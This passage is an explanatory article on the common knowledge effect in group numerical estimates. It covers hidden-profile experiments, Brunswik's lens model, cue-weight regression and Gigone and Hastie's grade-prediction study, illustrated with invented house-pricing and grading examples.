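# The common knowledge effect in group numerical estimates

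## Group estimates and the information behind them

When a group has to agree on a number, such as a grade, a price or a probability, a fact that all its members knew before they met influences their answer more than a fact that only one of them knew. This is called the common knowledge effect. The psychologists Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie reported it in *The Common Knowledge Effect* (1993), from an experiment in which groups of three predicted students' grades. Their work belongs to a branch of social psychology that studies how groups use, or fail to use, what their members separately know.

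Suppose three estate agents must agree on an asking price for a house. All three know that similar houses in the street sell for $400,000 and that this one's unusually large garden adds $30,000. One agent has been in the loft and knows that the roof needs replacing, which takes off $24,000. Another has noticed old wiring, which takes off $12,000. The third has read a planning notice for a road behind the house, which takes off $18,000. Assume that the amounts add up and that each agent correctly prices what he or she knows.

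Each of these facts is a cue, a single piece of information relevant to the quantity being estimated. The street price and the garden are shared information because every member of the group knew about them before discussion. The roof, the wiring and the road are unshared information because only one agent knew about each. If two of the three agents had spotted the wiring, it would be partly shared.

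The agents' member judgments are the figures they would write down working alone: $406,000, $418,000 and $412,000. The group estimate is the single figure they agree on after discussion. An averaged estimate is the mean or median of the member judgments, both $412,000 here, and requires no discussion. The mean and median can also differ widely. Sunstein (2005), a legal scholar who compares averaging with deliberation, reports a poll that asked law professors the weight of a space shuttle's fuel. The correct answer was four million pounds. Their median answer was 200,000 pounds, but one wild guess raised the mean to almost 56 million.

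The full-information estimate is the one a competent judge would make with every cue that any member holds. For this house it is $376,000. All three agents reasoned correctly from what they knew, yet each estimated at least $30,000 more. The full-information estimate may not be the true value, since a buyer might pay $350,000 for a reason none of the agents knew about. But the group could not have done better with the information it had, so this is the fair standard for judging its estimate.

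A cue's weight is how far an estimate moves when that cue changes and the others stay fixed. The common knowledge effect is the tendency for a cue's weight in the group estimate to rise with the number of members who held it before discussion. If the agents still settle on $412,000 after an hour of discussion, the garden has raised their price by its full $30,000, but the three defects, which should lower it by $54,000 in total, have lowered it by only $18,000.

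The name can be confusing because philosophers and game theorists use "common knowledge" for something stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines a proposition as mutual knowledge when each person knows it. For example, it is mutual knowledge that the instructor will be late if every student comes to class knowing it, even if each thinks that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The effect that Gigone and Hastie described requires only mutual knowledge. All three agents know about the garden, but each may believe that the other two never looked out of the back window.

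### The hidden profile

Most experiments on groups with divided information have asked them to pick an option, not to agree on a figure. The model for these experiments was a mock student election, which Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced with a worked example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Three people must choose between A and B. Seven equally convincing facts favour A and four favour B, so anyone who knew all eleven would choose A. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two of the other six facts for A, which the others don't know. Each person therefore has three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B before the discussion starts.

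Psychologists now call such a task a hidden profile. The shared information favours a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by pooling their unshared information. Leaving some facts unshared is not always enough to create one. If the members share four of the seven facts for A and each hold one of the remaining three, everybody has five facts against four and leans towards A from the start, so the group can choose well without pooling anything. Stasser and Titus judged options by the same standard as the full-information estimate. They treated the best option as the one that most of the group's collective information supported, and noted that a fuller set of facts might favour another.

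In the experiment, 228 students at Miami University read about three invented candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to pick one. Each candidate had a profile of 16 items, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative. Candidates B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. In one condition, every member read all 16 items about every candidate. In the other two conditions, every member read the same eight items about each candidate, plus two that nobody else in the group saw. Each member therefore read only ten items per candidate, but the four members together had all 16.

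In both of those conditions, Stasser and Titus gave every member the four neutral and four negative items about A but divided A's good points among them, two to each. In what they called the consensus condition, they also divided the negative items about B, so each member read four good things and one bad thing about B, against two good and four bad about A. In the conflict condition, they distributed the negative items about B and C so that two members would lean towards B and the other two towards C.

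Participants in every condition heard in advance that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others in the group might know things they did not. They could not tell which items the other three had also read, so the shared items were only mutual knowledge, meaning that all four knew them but did not know that the others did. Stasser and Titus nonetheless called such items "common knowledge" when they looked back on the study in 2003, using the term loosely, as is usual in this literature. Each student privately recorded a preference before and after the discussion. The table gives the percentage of students who favoured A, B and C at each point, and the percentage of groups that chose each.

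| Condition | Members before discussion (A / B / C) | Members after discussion (A / B / C) | Group decisions (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67 / 17 / 17 | 85 / 11 / 4 | 83 / 11 / 6 |
| Half shared, all members tilted towards B (consensus) | 25 / 61 / 14 | 20 / 75 / 5 | 24 / 71 / 5 |
| Half shared, members split between B and C (conflict) | 21 / 46 / 33 | 17 / 47 / 36 | 12 / 53 / 35 |

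Every group in the table had the same total stock of facts. If groups had pooled those facts and weighted them all equally, A should have won about as often in the lower two rows as in the top one. It won in 83% of the 18 groups that had read everything and in 18% of the 38 groups that had not. Discussion did not even push opinion in the right direction: in the consensus condition support for A slipped from 25% to 20% while support for B climbed to 75%. (Sunstein's retelling has members sharing 66% of the information in the first condition and 33% in a later one. The published method has them sharing all of it and half of it.)

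Disagreement did not help groups discover A's merits, though Stasser and Titus had expected that a group split between B and C would discuss the candidates more thoroughly and find them. Seven groups in the two unshared conditions did choose A, but each had at least two members who favoured A from the start. A crude rule, that the candidate with the most initial supporters wins, fits the data well. Across all three conditions, 47 groups began with a single front-runner, and 43 of them chose that candidate.

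Members' recall was consistent with this. If they had pooled their information, they would have learned bad things about the candidate they elected, yet in the unshared conditions their recall of the winner's bad points did not rise significantly after discussion. Their recall of the winner's good points did rise, though most of them had read those before the meeting. Stasser and Titus explained this by saying that a fact four people know has four chances of coming up, and that people argue for what they already prefer.

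Later work has mostly confirmed the failure. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision than when all members had all the information. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* found that groups still usually took the inferior option even when participants were paid and given identical preferences over the options, so that conflicting goals could not explain the result. Beliefs about the task seem to matter more. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students discussed a murder mystery with the critical clues unshared. Of the groups who thought they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, 67% did so, compared with 35% of those who thought the evidence was insufficient.

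### Choosing an option and estimating a number

Some of this evidence also applies to group estimates, but the common knowledge effect is about how much weight each piece of information gets, and a group's choice is a poor measure of that.

The seller might instead ask the estate agents only whether to list the house above or below $400,000. Each of the three alone would answer "above", but the answer with full information is "below", so this is a hidden profile. If the agent who saw the wiring mentions it, and the group takes it fully into account while the other two defects keep the influence they had in the average, the group's estimate drops from $412,000 to $404,000. The wiring now has three times its former weight, but the group's answer is still "above". An experimenter who recorded only that answer would conclude that the discussion had no effect.

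The error can also run the other way. If the roof had come up instead of the wiring, the price would have fallen to $396,000 and the answer would have changed to "below". The experimenter would count this as a success, although the group's estimate was still $20,000 too high and it was still giving two of the three defects a third of the weight they deserved. A choice reveals a change in weight only when the change makes the group switch options. The mock election has the same limitation. A group that elected B may have ignored A's scattered good points, or it may have given them considerable weight and still found them outnumbered. Stasser and Titus were right that unshared information had little impact on decisions, but their data don't show how much weight groups gave it before deciding.

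This is also why research on choices needs the hidden profile. If shared information already favours the best option, the group picks that option whether or not its members pool what they know, so the choice does not show whether they pooled it. The experimenter therefore has to make the shared information misleading. Research on estimates does not require this. One can ask how much the garden moved the price even when every shared cue was accurate and representative, and the common knowledge effect can be present in a group whose figure is good. Sunstein conflates the two ideas by treating hidden profiles as a product of the common knowledge effect. The effect may well explain many failures on hidden profiles, but a failure does not show how strong the effect was, and the effect can occur without a hidden profile.

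Compromise also works differently in numerical estimates than in elections. When four people are split between two candidates, they have no midpoint to choose, so one side has to give way, and in the mock election the smaller faction usually did. Agents who start at $406,000 and $418,000 can settle on $412,000 without anyone conceding an argument. Every member can shift the group's figure a little, including a member who would simply be outvoted in an election. A rule like "the front-runner wins" may therefore not describe how groups arrive at figures.

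Even so, later research has mostly studied choices. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes the standard hidden-profile task as picking one of several predefined options, and a review, *Collective Choice, Collaboration, and Communication* (2020), notes that much of the research on collective choice concerns hidden profiles. Little of this work involves numbers, though its terms can suggest otherwise. Stasser and Titus call their election task "judgmental" because no accepted logic proves one answer correct, and the murder-mystery groups who were "making a judgment" were naming a suspect. Studies of choices and studies of estimates also tend to be given the same label. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a paper on groups of language models, correctly describes the effect as groups giving more weight to information that more members hold, but it lists Gigone and Hastie's study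 under hidden-profile research, although their groups were estimating grades.

A single estimate isn't enough to determine how much weight a group gave each piece of information. If the agents announce $404,000, they may have given the wiring its full weight and the other two defects a third of theirs, or they may have given all three defects a little under half. To tell which, a researcher has to have the same agents price many houses, some with bad roofs and some with good ones, and measure how much the price changes with each cue.

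## How the lens model measures what a group's estimate responds to

Psychologists use the lens model to measure how much an estimate changes with each cue. Egon Brunswik developed the model in his research on visual perception. People cannot directly perceive how far away an object is, so they infer it from imperfect cues, such as the size of its image on the retina. The cues stand between the object and the perceiver like a lens, a comparison that *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) credits to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider.

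The model has two sides, the true value and the estimate, and the cues relate to both. For a house, the true value is here the price at which it eventually sells, and the estimate is an agent's. A bad roof lowers both the sale price and the agent's estimate. The agent's accuracy depends largely on how closely each cue's effect on the estimate matches its effect on the price.

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, pioneered the use of the model for judgments of this kind (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). In a 1955 study that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was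 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation.

### Recovering one judge's cue weights

Suppose an estate agent values eight houses before they sell. The houses' records differ only in whether the garden is unusually large and whether the roof needs replacing. Prices are in thousands of dollars.

| House | Large garden | Bad roof | Agent's estimate | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
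| 1 | no | no | 406 | 412 |
| 2 | no | no | 394 | 388 |
| 3 | yes | no | 436 | 442 |
| 4 | yes | no | 424 | 418 |
| 5 | no | yes | 398 | 388 |
| 6 | no | yes | 386 | 364 |
| 7 | yes | yes | 416 | 418 |
| 8 | yes | yes | 428 | 394 |

Every combination of garden and roof occurs twice, so the cue weights are differences between averages. The agent's estimates average 426 for houses with large gardens and 396 for the rest, so a large garden raises her estimate by 30. They average 407 for bad roofs and 415 for sound ones, so a bad roof lowers it by 8. A large garden also raises the average sale price by 30, but a bad roof lowers it by 24, three times as much as it lowers her estimate.

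Real cases are rarely so balanced, and researchers then use multiple regression. This is a procedure for finding the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the actual figures, by making the total of the squared gaps as small as it can be. Here it gives two formulas:

Agent's estimate = 400 + 30 (if large garden) − 8 (if bad roof)

Sale price = 400 + 30 (if large garden) − 24 (if bad roof)

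Neither formula fits exactly. The agent's estimates each differ from her own formula by 6, and the sale prices differ from theirs by 12.

People don't reliably report their own cue weights, so it isn't enough to ask the agent how much she takes off for a roof. In a newsletter of the Brunswik Society (1995), Clare Harries of Plymouth University described a study of British family doctors' decisions. The doctors' accounts of which cues they used agreed better with the cues they chose to look at than with the cues that influenced their decisions.

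### The lens model equation

In 1964 several researchers, among them Ledyard Tucker, worked out how the two formulas determine a judge's accuracy. The result is the lens model equation:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Every term in the lens model equation is a correlation. The table explains each one and gives its value for the eight houses and its average in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis of individual judgments in 259 task environments.

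| Term | What it measures | Eight houses | Average in Karelaia and Hogarth |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_a (achievement) | How closely the judge's estimates follow the true values | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| G (matching) | How closely the predictions of the two formulas follow each other | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| R_e (predictability) | How closely the true values follow their own formula | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| R_s (consistency) | How closely the judge's estimates follow her own formula | 0.93 | 0.80 |
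| C | How closely the parts that the two formulas leave unexplained follow each other | 0.50 | 0.05 |

For the houses, the first term of the equation is 0.72 and the second is 0.10, which add up to the agent's accuracy of 0.82. The first term is the part of her accuracy that comes from using the recorded cues. It falls if she weights them badly (low G), if she prices similar houses differently from day to day (low R_s), or if the cues themselves are poor guides to sale prices (low R_e), which she can't control.

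The second half is accuracy that the formulas don't capture. For six of the eight houses, the agent's estimate and the sale price were either both above or both below what their respective formulas predicted. Perhaps she looked at the kitchens, which nobody recorded. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.13 in studies where judges had to identify or infer the cues themselves, against 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. They took the difference as a sign that judges were using information the investigators had left out of their models. This matters for groups because members of a real committee bring knowledge that no experimenter gave them.

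G can be high even when a judge gives a cue far too little weight. The agent scores 0.92 although she deducts only a third of what a bad roof costs, because gardens account for most of the variation in both formulas and she gets gardens right. A group could likewise have a high G while giving unshared information far too little weight, so anyone looking for the common knowledge effect has to examine the individual cue weights.

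### From one judge to a group

In 1965, Hammond used the lens model to explain why two people judging the same cases disagree, which was a first step towards applying it to groups. Dhami and Olsson (2008) review this work in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*. The one-person model lacks two stages that occur when a group must agree on a figure. Collins describes them in *Group deliberation*, drawing on a textbook by Newell and colleagues. First, each member forms a judgment from the cues they have, and may revise it after hearing the others. The group then combines the members' judgments into one figure.

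Researchers can still treat the group as a single judge and regress its estimates on the cues. Gigone and Hastie did this and summarised the results in the same Brunswik Society newsletter. By then they had run three studies and found the common knowledge effect in both numerical estimates and yes-or-no choices.

Such a regression shows how much a cue moved the group's estimate, but not how. Gigone and Hastie therefore developed a more general model to estimate the effect of discussing a cue. To see the problem it addresses, suppose three agents price many houses together, and only one of them, Ann, ever knows the state of the roof. She correctly takes off $24,000 for a bad one. If the group averaged its members' judgments, a bad roof would lower its estimate by $8,000. But suppose the regression shows that the estimate falls by $14,000.

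The extra $6,000 could have come about in two ways. Ann may have told the others about the roof, and they may have lowered their figures. Or they may never have talked about roofs but generally deferred to Ann, so that her figure had a weight of 58% in the group's estimate instead of a third. A second regression, which predicts the group estimate from the three members' judgments and the cues together, can separate these explanations as long as Ann's figures also vary for reasons other than roofs. If the group deferred to her, her judgment will have a weight of 0.58 and the roof will have no weight of its own. If she persuaded them about the roof, her judgment will have the ordinary weight of a third, and a bad roof will lower the estimate by a further $6,000.

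Reimer and Hoffrage (2003), in *Information Aggregation in Groups*, complained that research on group decisions had largely ignored the strategies members use and the validity of each cue. They named as an exception a 1996 model by Gigone and Hastie, built on the lens model. They noted that it allowed cues to have unequal weights, unlike the usual hidden-profile standard of counting facts.

### Judging whether the group is accurate

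Knowing what influenced an estimate does not show whether it was accurate. Gigone and Hastie addressed accuracy in *Proper Analysis of the Accuracy of Group Judgments* (1997), a review in which they blamed slow progress in the field partly on research methods that were hard to compare and often substandard. The remedy they had described in the newsletter was to analyse the mean squared error and include the lens model equation in the analysis.

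A correlation is not enough because it ignores the level of the estimates. The three agents in the previous section overpriced a house by $36,000. If every house they valued had the same three defects, similarly divided among the agents, they could overprice every house by exactly $36,000 and their estimates would still correlate perfectly with the full-information estimates. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would not change if a judge doubled every difference between houses.

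The mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between estimates and true values, picks up both faults. It divides into three parts:

MSE = (M_s − M_e)² + (S_s − S_e)² + 2 S_s S_e (1 − r_a)

M is a mean and S is a standard deviation, which measures how widely figures spread around their mean. The subscript s marks the judge's estimates and e marks the true values. The first part of the error is bias, meaning that the estimates are too high or too low on average. The second is a difference in spread between the estimates and the true values, and the third is a lack of correlation between them. Since the third part contains r_a, one can substitute the lens model equation for r_a and trace that part of the error to poor matching, inconsistency or unpredictable cases.

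For the agent with the eight houses, the three parts are 64, 36 and 136, which add up to 236. Her typical error, the square root of that, is about $15,400. She is $8,000 too high on average, and her estimates spread less widely than the sale prices. Her neglect of roofs contributes to all three parts, because it raises her average, narrows the spread of her estimates and weakens their correlation with the sale prices. If she took off the full $24,000 for a bad roof and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 236 to 108. The cue weights are a better guide to what caused her error than the three parts are.

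A group's error also has to be judged against a benchmark, such as its members' accuracy. Collins reports that Gigone and Hastie's review found groups tended to be more accurate than their typical member and less accurate than their best one. An earlier review by Hill had put groups at about the level of their second-best member. Stern (2017) cites several studies in which groups did better, matching their most accurate member.

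Comparing a group with its typical member is too easy a test of whether discussion helped. If two agents estimate $406,000 and $418,000 and the house sells for $412,000, averaging their estimates gives the exact price without any discussion. To credit the discussion, we have to compare the group's estimate with the average of its members' estimates. The best member is a harder standard and a slightly unfair one, because nobody knows who that is until the house sells, and in a short series of cases the best member may just have been lucky.

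Even the best member's estimate can be too lenient a benchmark for the common knowledge effect. If the three agents with the divided defects give the wiring its full weight and settle on $404,000, their estimate is more accurate than their typical member's, their average and their best member's, which was $406,000. But it is still $28,000 above the full-information estimate, and only a comparison with that figure shows the error.

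### What the method requires

Eight houses are enough for an invented example, but real judgments are noisier, so estimating cue weights from them takes more cases. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, each person made 88 judgments on average. A researcher can estimate a group's cue weights, and so detect the common knowledge effect, without knowing what the houses sold for. The researcher needs the sale prices to find out how well each cue predicted them and whether the group's weights were mistaken. Gigone and Hastie's groups predicted the grades of many students, and the actual grades were known. A group that estimates a single probability of AI catastrophe makes only one judgment, and there is no known true value to compare it with.

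The regression also assumes that a judge applies the same weights throughout. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, imagine a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers and hears the right answer after each guess. The tourist may count floors at one building and compare the next with its neighbours, and will probably learn along the way. Fitting one set of weights to the whole tour averages over these changes, so they look like inconsistency. The same could happen with a committee that improves over a long series of cases.

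Some psychologists doubt that people weigh and add cues. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that people often go through the cues in order of importance and decide on the first one that separates the options. This can work well. Reimer and Hoffrage simulated four-person committees choosing among three job candidates described by 20 cues. In one environment where a few cues were much more valid than the rest, committees whose members decided this way chose correctly 73% of the time, against 55% for committees whose members counted up all the cues. But this was a simulation, and it tested choices rather than estimates. Scholten and colleagues cite experiments by Arndt Bröder in which most participants used this kind of shortcut only under tight constraints, such as having to pay for each cue, and otherwise weighed and added. For estimates, a weighted sum seems a fair approximation, though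 it can fail badly in particular cases. If a buyer plans to demolish the house, the roof is irrelevant, and a single weight for roofs is wrong both for that house and for the others. Ordinary linear regression is also not the best tool for yes-or-no outcomes, as Hamm and Yang (2016) point out in *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*.

G is particularly sensitive to such errors. It is usually estimated with a separate regression for each judge, and Leipold and colleagues showed in simulations that this method can be severely biased when the researcher omits a cue or an interaction between cues. A hierarchical model, which estimates all the judges' weights together, gave more accurate results.

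Correlated cues make it hard to separate their effects even when the formula is right. Suppose the agent had valued only houses 3 to 6, where the large gardens all come with sound roofs and the ordinary gardens all come with bad ones. Her estimates average 430 for the houses with large gardens and 392 for the other two. The difference of 38 might be 30 for the garden and 8 for the roof, or 14 and 24, and regression can't determine which. If the correlation were weaker, regression could estimate the two effects separately, but imprecisely.

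Experimenters can avoid this by inventing cases in which the cues are unrelated, but the houses they describe will then be unlike those on the market. Brunswik wanted studies to use representative cases, and Kaufmann and colleagues regret that many lens-model studies do not. To study the common knowledge effect, experimenters can instead vary who receives a cue. If the roof moves the group's estimate further when all three agents know about it than when only one does, and the houses are otherwise comparable, the importance of roofs cannot explain the difference.

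## The experiment on predicting students' grades

In Gigone and Hastie's 1993 experiment, groups of three read short descriptions of students who had taken a course. Each member first predicted the students' grades alone, and then the three met and agreed on a grade for each student. Some cues in the descriptions went to all three members, some to two, and some to only one. If a cue has more influence when more members hold it, as Gigone and Hastie expected, a cue given to two members should influence the group's grade more than a cue given to one and less than a cue given to all three.

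Nobody can prove from a short description that a student got a B, whereas someone who solves an equation can usually show the others that the answer is right. Gigone and Hastie's 1997 review, quoted in Sunstein's *Group Judgments* (2004), concluded that groups tend to do about as well as their average member when solutions are hard to demonstrate. The grades experiment therefore tested groups on a kind of task where discussion usually helps little.

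### Shared cues had more influence

Shared cues did move the group estimates more than unshared cues. This would not happen in a group that pooled its information perfectly. If skipping lectures lowers a student's grade by 12 points, the group should subtract 12 points from its estimate whether one member or all three have read that the student skips lectures.

Comparing facts known to three members with facts known to one does not show how a fact's influence rises in between. Influence might rise evenly with each extra member who knows the fact, as it would under averaging, or it might jump once a second member can back up the first. A jump would suggest that members believe a fact more readily when somebody else confirms it, which is a different process and would need a different remedy.

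### Tracing the effect to member judgments

Shared cues could gain their extra influence before or during the meeting. Before the meeting, a cue that all three members know can affect all three judgments, while a cue that only one member knows can affect only that member's. During the meeting, members might discuss shared cues more or trust them more.

To separate these explanations, Gigone and Hastie checked whether the distribution of a cue still affected the group estimate after they controlled for the members' judgments. They found no effect and inferred that the cues had influenced the group through the judgments that members made before discussion, and that the number of members who had a cue mattered for the same reason. Psychologists call this a mediation test because it checks whether one thing affects another through something in between.

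An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose grades run from 0 to 100 and all three group members know every student's score on an entrance test. They predict 80 for a student with a good score and 76 for one with a slightly weaker score. They assume a student attended the lectures unless they have read otherwise, and they subtract 12 points if they have read that the student skipped most of them. Only one member, Ruth, has read that Carl skipped most lectures.

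| Student | What the members know | Member judgments | Group estimate if they average | Group estimate if Ruth half persuades the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Good score, attended | 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ben | Good score, skipped lectures (all three know) | 68, 68, 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Carl | Good score, skipped lectures (only Ruth knows) | 68, 80, 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Dana | Weaker score, attended | 76, 76, 76 | 76 | 76 |

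A researcher first regresses the group estimates on the cues, letting each cue's weight depend on how many members held it. The common knowledge effect is the greater weight a cue gets when more members hold it. For example, if the group averages its members' estimates, skipped lectures lower the group's estimate by 12 points when everybody knows about them (Ben compared with Amy) and by 4 when only Ruth does (Carl compared with Amy).

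The researcher then adds the member judgments to the regression, as with Ann and the roof. In effect, this compares students for whom the members made similar predictions for different reasons. The predictions for Carl and Dana both average 76, although Carl skipped lectures and Dana did not. A group that averages will give both of them 76. Once we know the three predictions, knowing who had read about the lectures doesn't help us predict the group's figure. But suppose Ruth persuades the other two members to take off half as many points for the skipped lectures as she did. Their figures for Carl fall to 74, and the group gives him 72 while Dana still gets 76. The lectures now influence the group's figure in a way that the member judgments can't account for.

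For a single cue, one can write the second regression like this:

Group estimate = a + w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + w₃M₃ + b × (cue) + d × (cue × number of members who held it)

The Ms are the member judgments and the ws are their weights. If the researcher leaves out the member judgments, d measures the whole common knowledge effect. If the researcher includes them, d measures only the part they don't explain. Gigone and Hastie found no sign of that part.

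The result suggests that discussion did not cause the common knowledge effect. Members made their own predictions before the discussion, so it cannot have shaped them. If discussion had favoured shared cues, the group estimates should have depended on those cues more than the members' own predictions already did.

Later accounts often leave out this part of the finding. Sunstein says the most obvious explanation of the effect is that shared information is more likely to come up in discussion, and adds that it gains further influence as the discussion goes on. That may well be true of some groups, but the mediation result doesn't support it as an explanation of the grades experiment. Even Hastie (2011), in *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, uses "common knowledge effect" to mean a tendency to dwell on shared information and neglect to pool the rest. That definition describes what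 groups discuss, whereas the 1993 experiment found a difference in cue weights and could not trace it to the discussion.

Rothmund's (2011) interpretation stays closer to the result: members give little weight to what they discuss and instead negotiate how much each person's original preference should count. This seems plausible for many groups. Hastie, for example, describes a team of intelligence analysts who compare their estimates of the number of troops at a border and then settle on an informal average or vote.

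### What the mediation test cannot rule out

The null result is evidence only against effects large enough for the data to reveal. Suppose discussion made groups take off 13 points instead of 12 when all three members knew about the lectures. Group estimates are noisy, so a regression could easily miss a one-point difference.

Opposite effects could also cancel out. Imagine many groups like Ruth's. In half of them, the member who knows about the lectures partly persuades the others, and the group gives Carl 72. In the rest, the two who don't know overrule her, and the group gives him 80. These estimates average 76, the same as if every group had averaged its members' estimates. Discussion would have changed every group's estimate, but the regression would show only some extra scatter.

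Discussion might add weight to both shared and unshared cues. Members may repeat the facts they all know, which makes those facts seem important, while an unshared fact could impress two of the three members because it is new to them. If the group's estimates were 4 points below its members' average for both Ben and Carl, at 64 and 72, d would be zero. The discussion's influence would show up in b instead, so a researcher has to look at both b and d to know whether discussion matters.

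Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, also found a difference between what groups talk about and what affects them. Three-person groups had to decide which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. Every member received the same half of the information, and the experimenters divided the other half evenly among the three so that the right answer was not obvious beforehand. The groups talked more about the shared information, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. These groups were making choices, so the result doesn't contradict the one on grades. It does show that discussing unshared information can matter in a group of three, and that the time a group spends on a fact is a poor guide to its influence.

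The mediation test alone also cannot explain why discussion added so little. Ruth may never have mentioned the lectures, or she may have mentioned them while the others stuck to their figures. The regression would look the same in either case. Rothmund's account covers groups that discuss the unshared facts and then ignore them. A rule that everyone must report what they know would do little for such groups, but it might be enough for groups in which nobody mentions the unshared facts.

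The procedure may have contributed too. Each member had settled on a number before the meeting, and three people with numbers can finish quickly by choosing one in between. People who arrive without a number might spend longer discussing the facts. All the groups made individual predictions first, so controlling for those predictions cannot show what would have happened without them. The evidence also comes from a single experiment on grades, though Lavery and colleagues later studied the question with probability judgments.

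### Discussion did not make the estimates more accurate

The group estimates were no more accurate than the average of the members' judgments. Sunstein quotes Gigone and Hastie's remark that this was true even though the groups had more information than any individual member. He concludes that the groups could have skipped the discussion and averaged their members' predictions without losing accuracy.

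This accuracy result overlaps with the mediation result, because a group whose estimates stay close to the average of its members' judgments will be about as accurate as that average. The two should therefore not count as independent evidence that discussion failed. However, a group can rely entirely on member judgments and still beat their average if it gives more weight to whichever member knows most about the case. For example, the full-information estimate for Carl is 68, which is also Ruth's prediction. A group that recognised this and adopted her figure would remove an 8-point error without the other members reconsidering any cues. The accuracy result adds evidence that Gigone and Hastie's groups did not do this often or well enough to improve on the average.

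How much accuracy the groups missed depends on how useful the unshared cues were. If students who skip lectures also tend to have weak test scores, then a group that already knows the scores gains little from hearing about attendance, and even perfect pooling would barely beat the average. A large common knowledge effect may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

The result is still more informative than many similar ones, because the group members had information to share with each other. In the published version of the same article (2005), Sunstein reports no significant difference between deliberating groups and average individuals in estimates such as the number of beans in a jar or the length of a line. But everyone who looks at a jar sees the same beans, so the members have little to tell each other. Sunstein also mentions a study in which groups estimated the populations of American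 cities as well as their most accurate member did, though he calls this atypical. Perhaps people can more easily recognise who knows the population of Denver than who is best at predicting a stranger's grades.

### Members did not notice the effect

Gigone and Hastie also found that members were unaware of the common knowledge effect's influence on how they used information. People are often wrong about their own cue weights, as the family doctors in Harries's study were. But if the effect comes from member judgments, there is a simpler reason why nobody would notice it. Nobody in Ruth's group makes a mistake that she could catch by examining her own reasoning. Ruth takes off the full 12 points for the lectures, and the other two take off nothing because they have read nothing about the lectures. All three could truthfully say that they used everything they knew. The lectures get too little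 weight only in the group's figure, and someone would have to know what each member had read to see this.

Asking members whether they gave all the information a fair hearing is therefore a poor way to check for the effect. Their confidence is probably no better a sign. Sunstein cites a 1995 paper by Heath and Gonzalez, who found that interacting with others made people more confident in their decisions without improving the decisions.

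### Groups that overruled their majorities

Gigone and Hastie published a study of small-group choice in 1997, separate from their review of the same year, and found the common knowledge effect again. They also found that groups sometimes overruled the majority of their members, and that when they did, they usually chose the correct option.

Groups that only counted votes would never do this. Random reversals would not explain it well either, if majorities were right more often than not. Suppose 100 groups start out divided, with the majority right in 60. If groups overruled one majority in five, whether it was right or wrong, they would abandon 12 correct majorities and 8 mistaken ones, so most reversals would be errors. For most reversals to be correct, groups would have to overrule mistaken majorities at a considerably higher rate than correct ones.

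An experiment from 1938 found a difference in that direction. According to Sunstein, Robert Thorndike had 1,200 people answer true-false questions on subjects such as art, geography and politics, first alone and then in groups of four to six. Groups adopted the majority's answer 79% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, groups did modestly better than individuals, answering 66% of the questions correctly compared with 62%.

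The discussion in the 1997 study may have spread the facts that the minority held, but a majority can also lose without learning those facts. Suppose Ruth and two others have to say whether Carl will get a B, which requires 78 points. The other two each predict 80 and say yes. Ruth predicts 68 and says no. The group would say yes in a majority vote. But the average of the three predictions is 76, so the group will say no if it bases its answer on the average. Ruth's answer wins because her prediction is much further from 78 than the others' are. Her prediction is further away because she knows something important that they don't, which is also why her answer is right.

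The lectures still have only a third of their proper weight here, much as the estate agents could reach the right answer while giving too little weight to two of the defects. The 1997 result is therefore compatible with the grades result even if discussion contributed nothing in either study.

The results are also compatible if discussion did contribute something. A cue weight summarises many cases, and groups may treat those cases differently. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, one member knows a fact that should decide the matter, and the group sides with her in 30, overruling a mistaken majority each time. If every member had known the fact, it might have decided all 100 cases. The number of members who know the fact still makes a large difference to its influence.

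The experimenter can check whether members were persuaded by asking for their own predictions again after the discussion. If the two who predicted 80 for Carl still do, the group compromised without anyone changing their mind. If they now predict 72, something in the discussion changed their minds, but it could have been Ruth's number or her apparent confidence rather than the information about the lectures. The experimenter would also need to record whether she mentioned the lectures.

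Persuasion may be more common in choices than in estimates. According to research by Robert MacCoun that Sunstein cites, groups tend to converge on the truth if at least some members favour the right answer from the start and the group can recognise a demonstration that it is right. A correct minority meets the first condition. It also has a motive to present its evidence, because it can't settle for a midpoint in a choice. When the group only has to agree on a number, Ruth can accept 76 without mentioning the lectures.

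## How averaging gives widely held information more weight

When Ruth's group averaged its members' predictions for Carl, the arithmetic alone produced the common knowledge effect. Any group that averages its members' estimates will show the same effect, even if the members never meet.

Suppose n of a group's N members hold a cue, and each of them gives it the weight b. If the cue changes by one unit, n of the member judgments move by b and the rest stay where they were. The judgments move by n × b in total, so their mean moves by a fraction of b:

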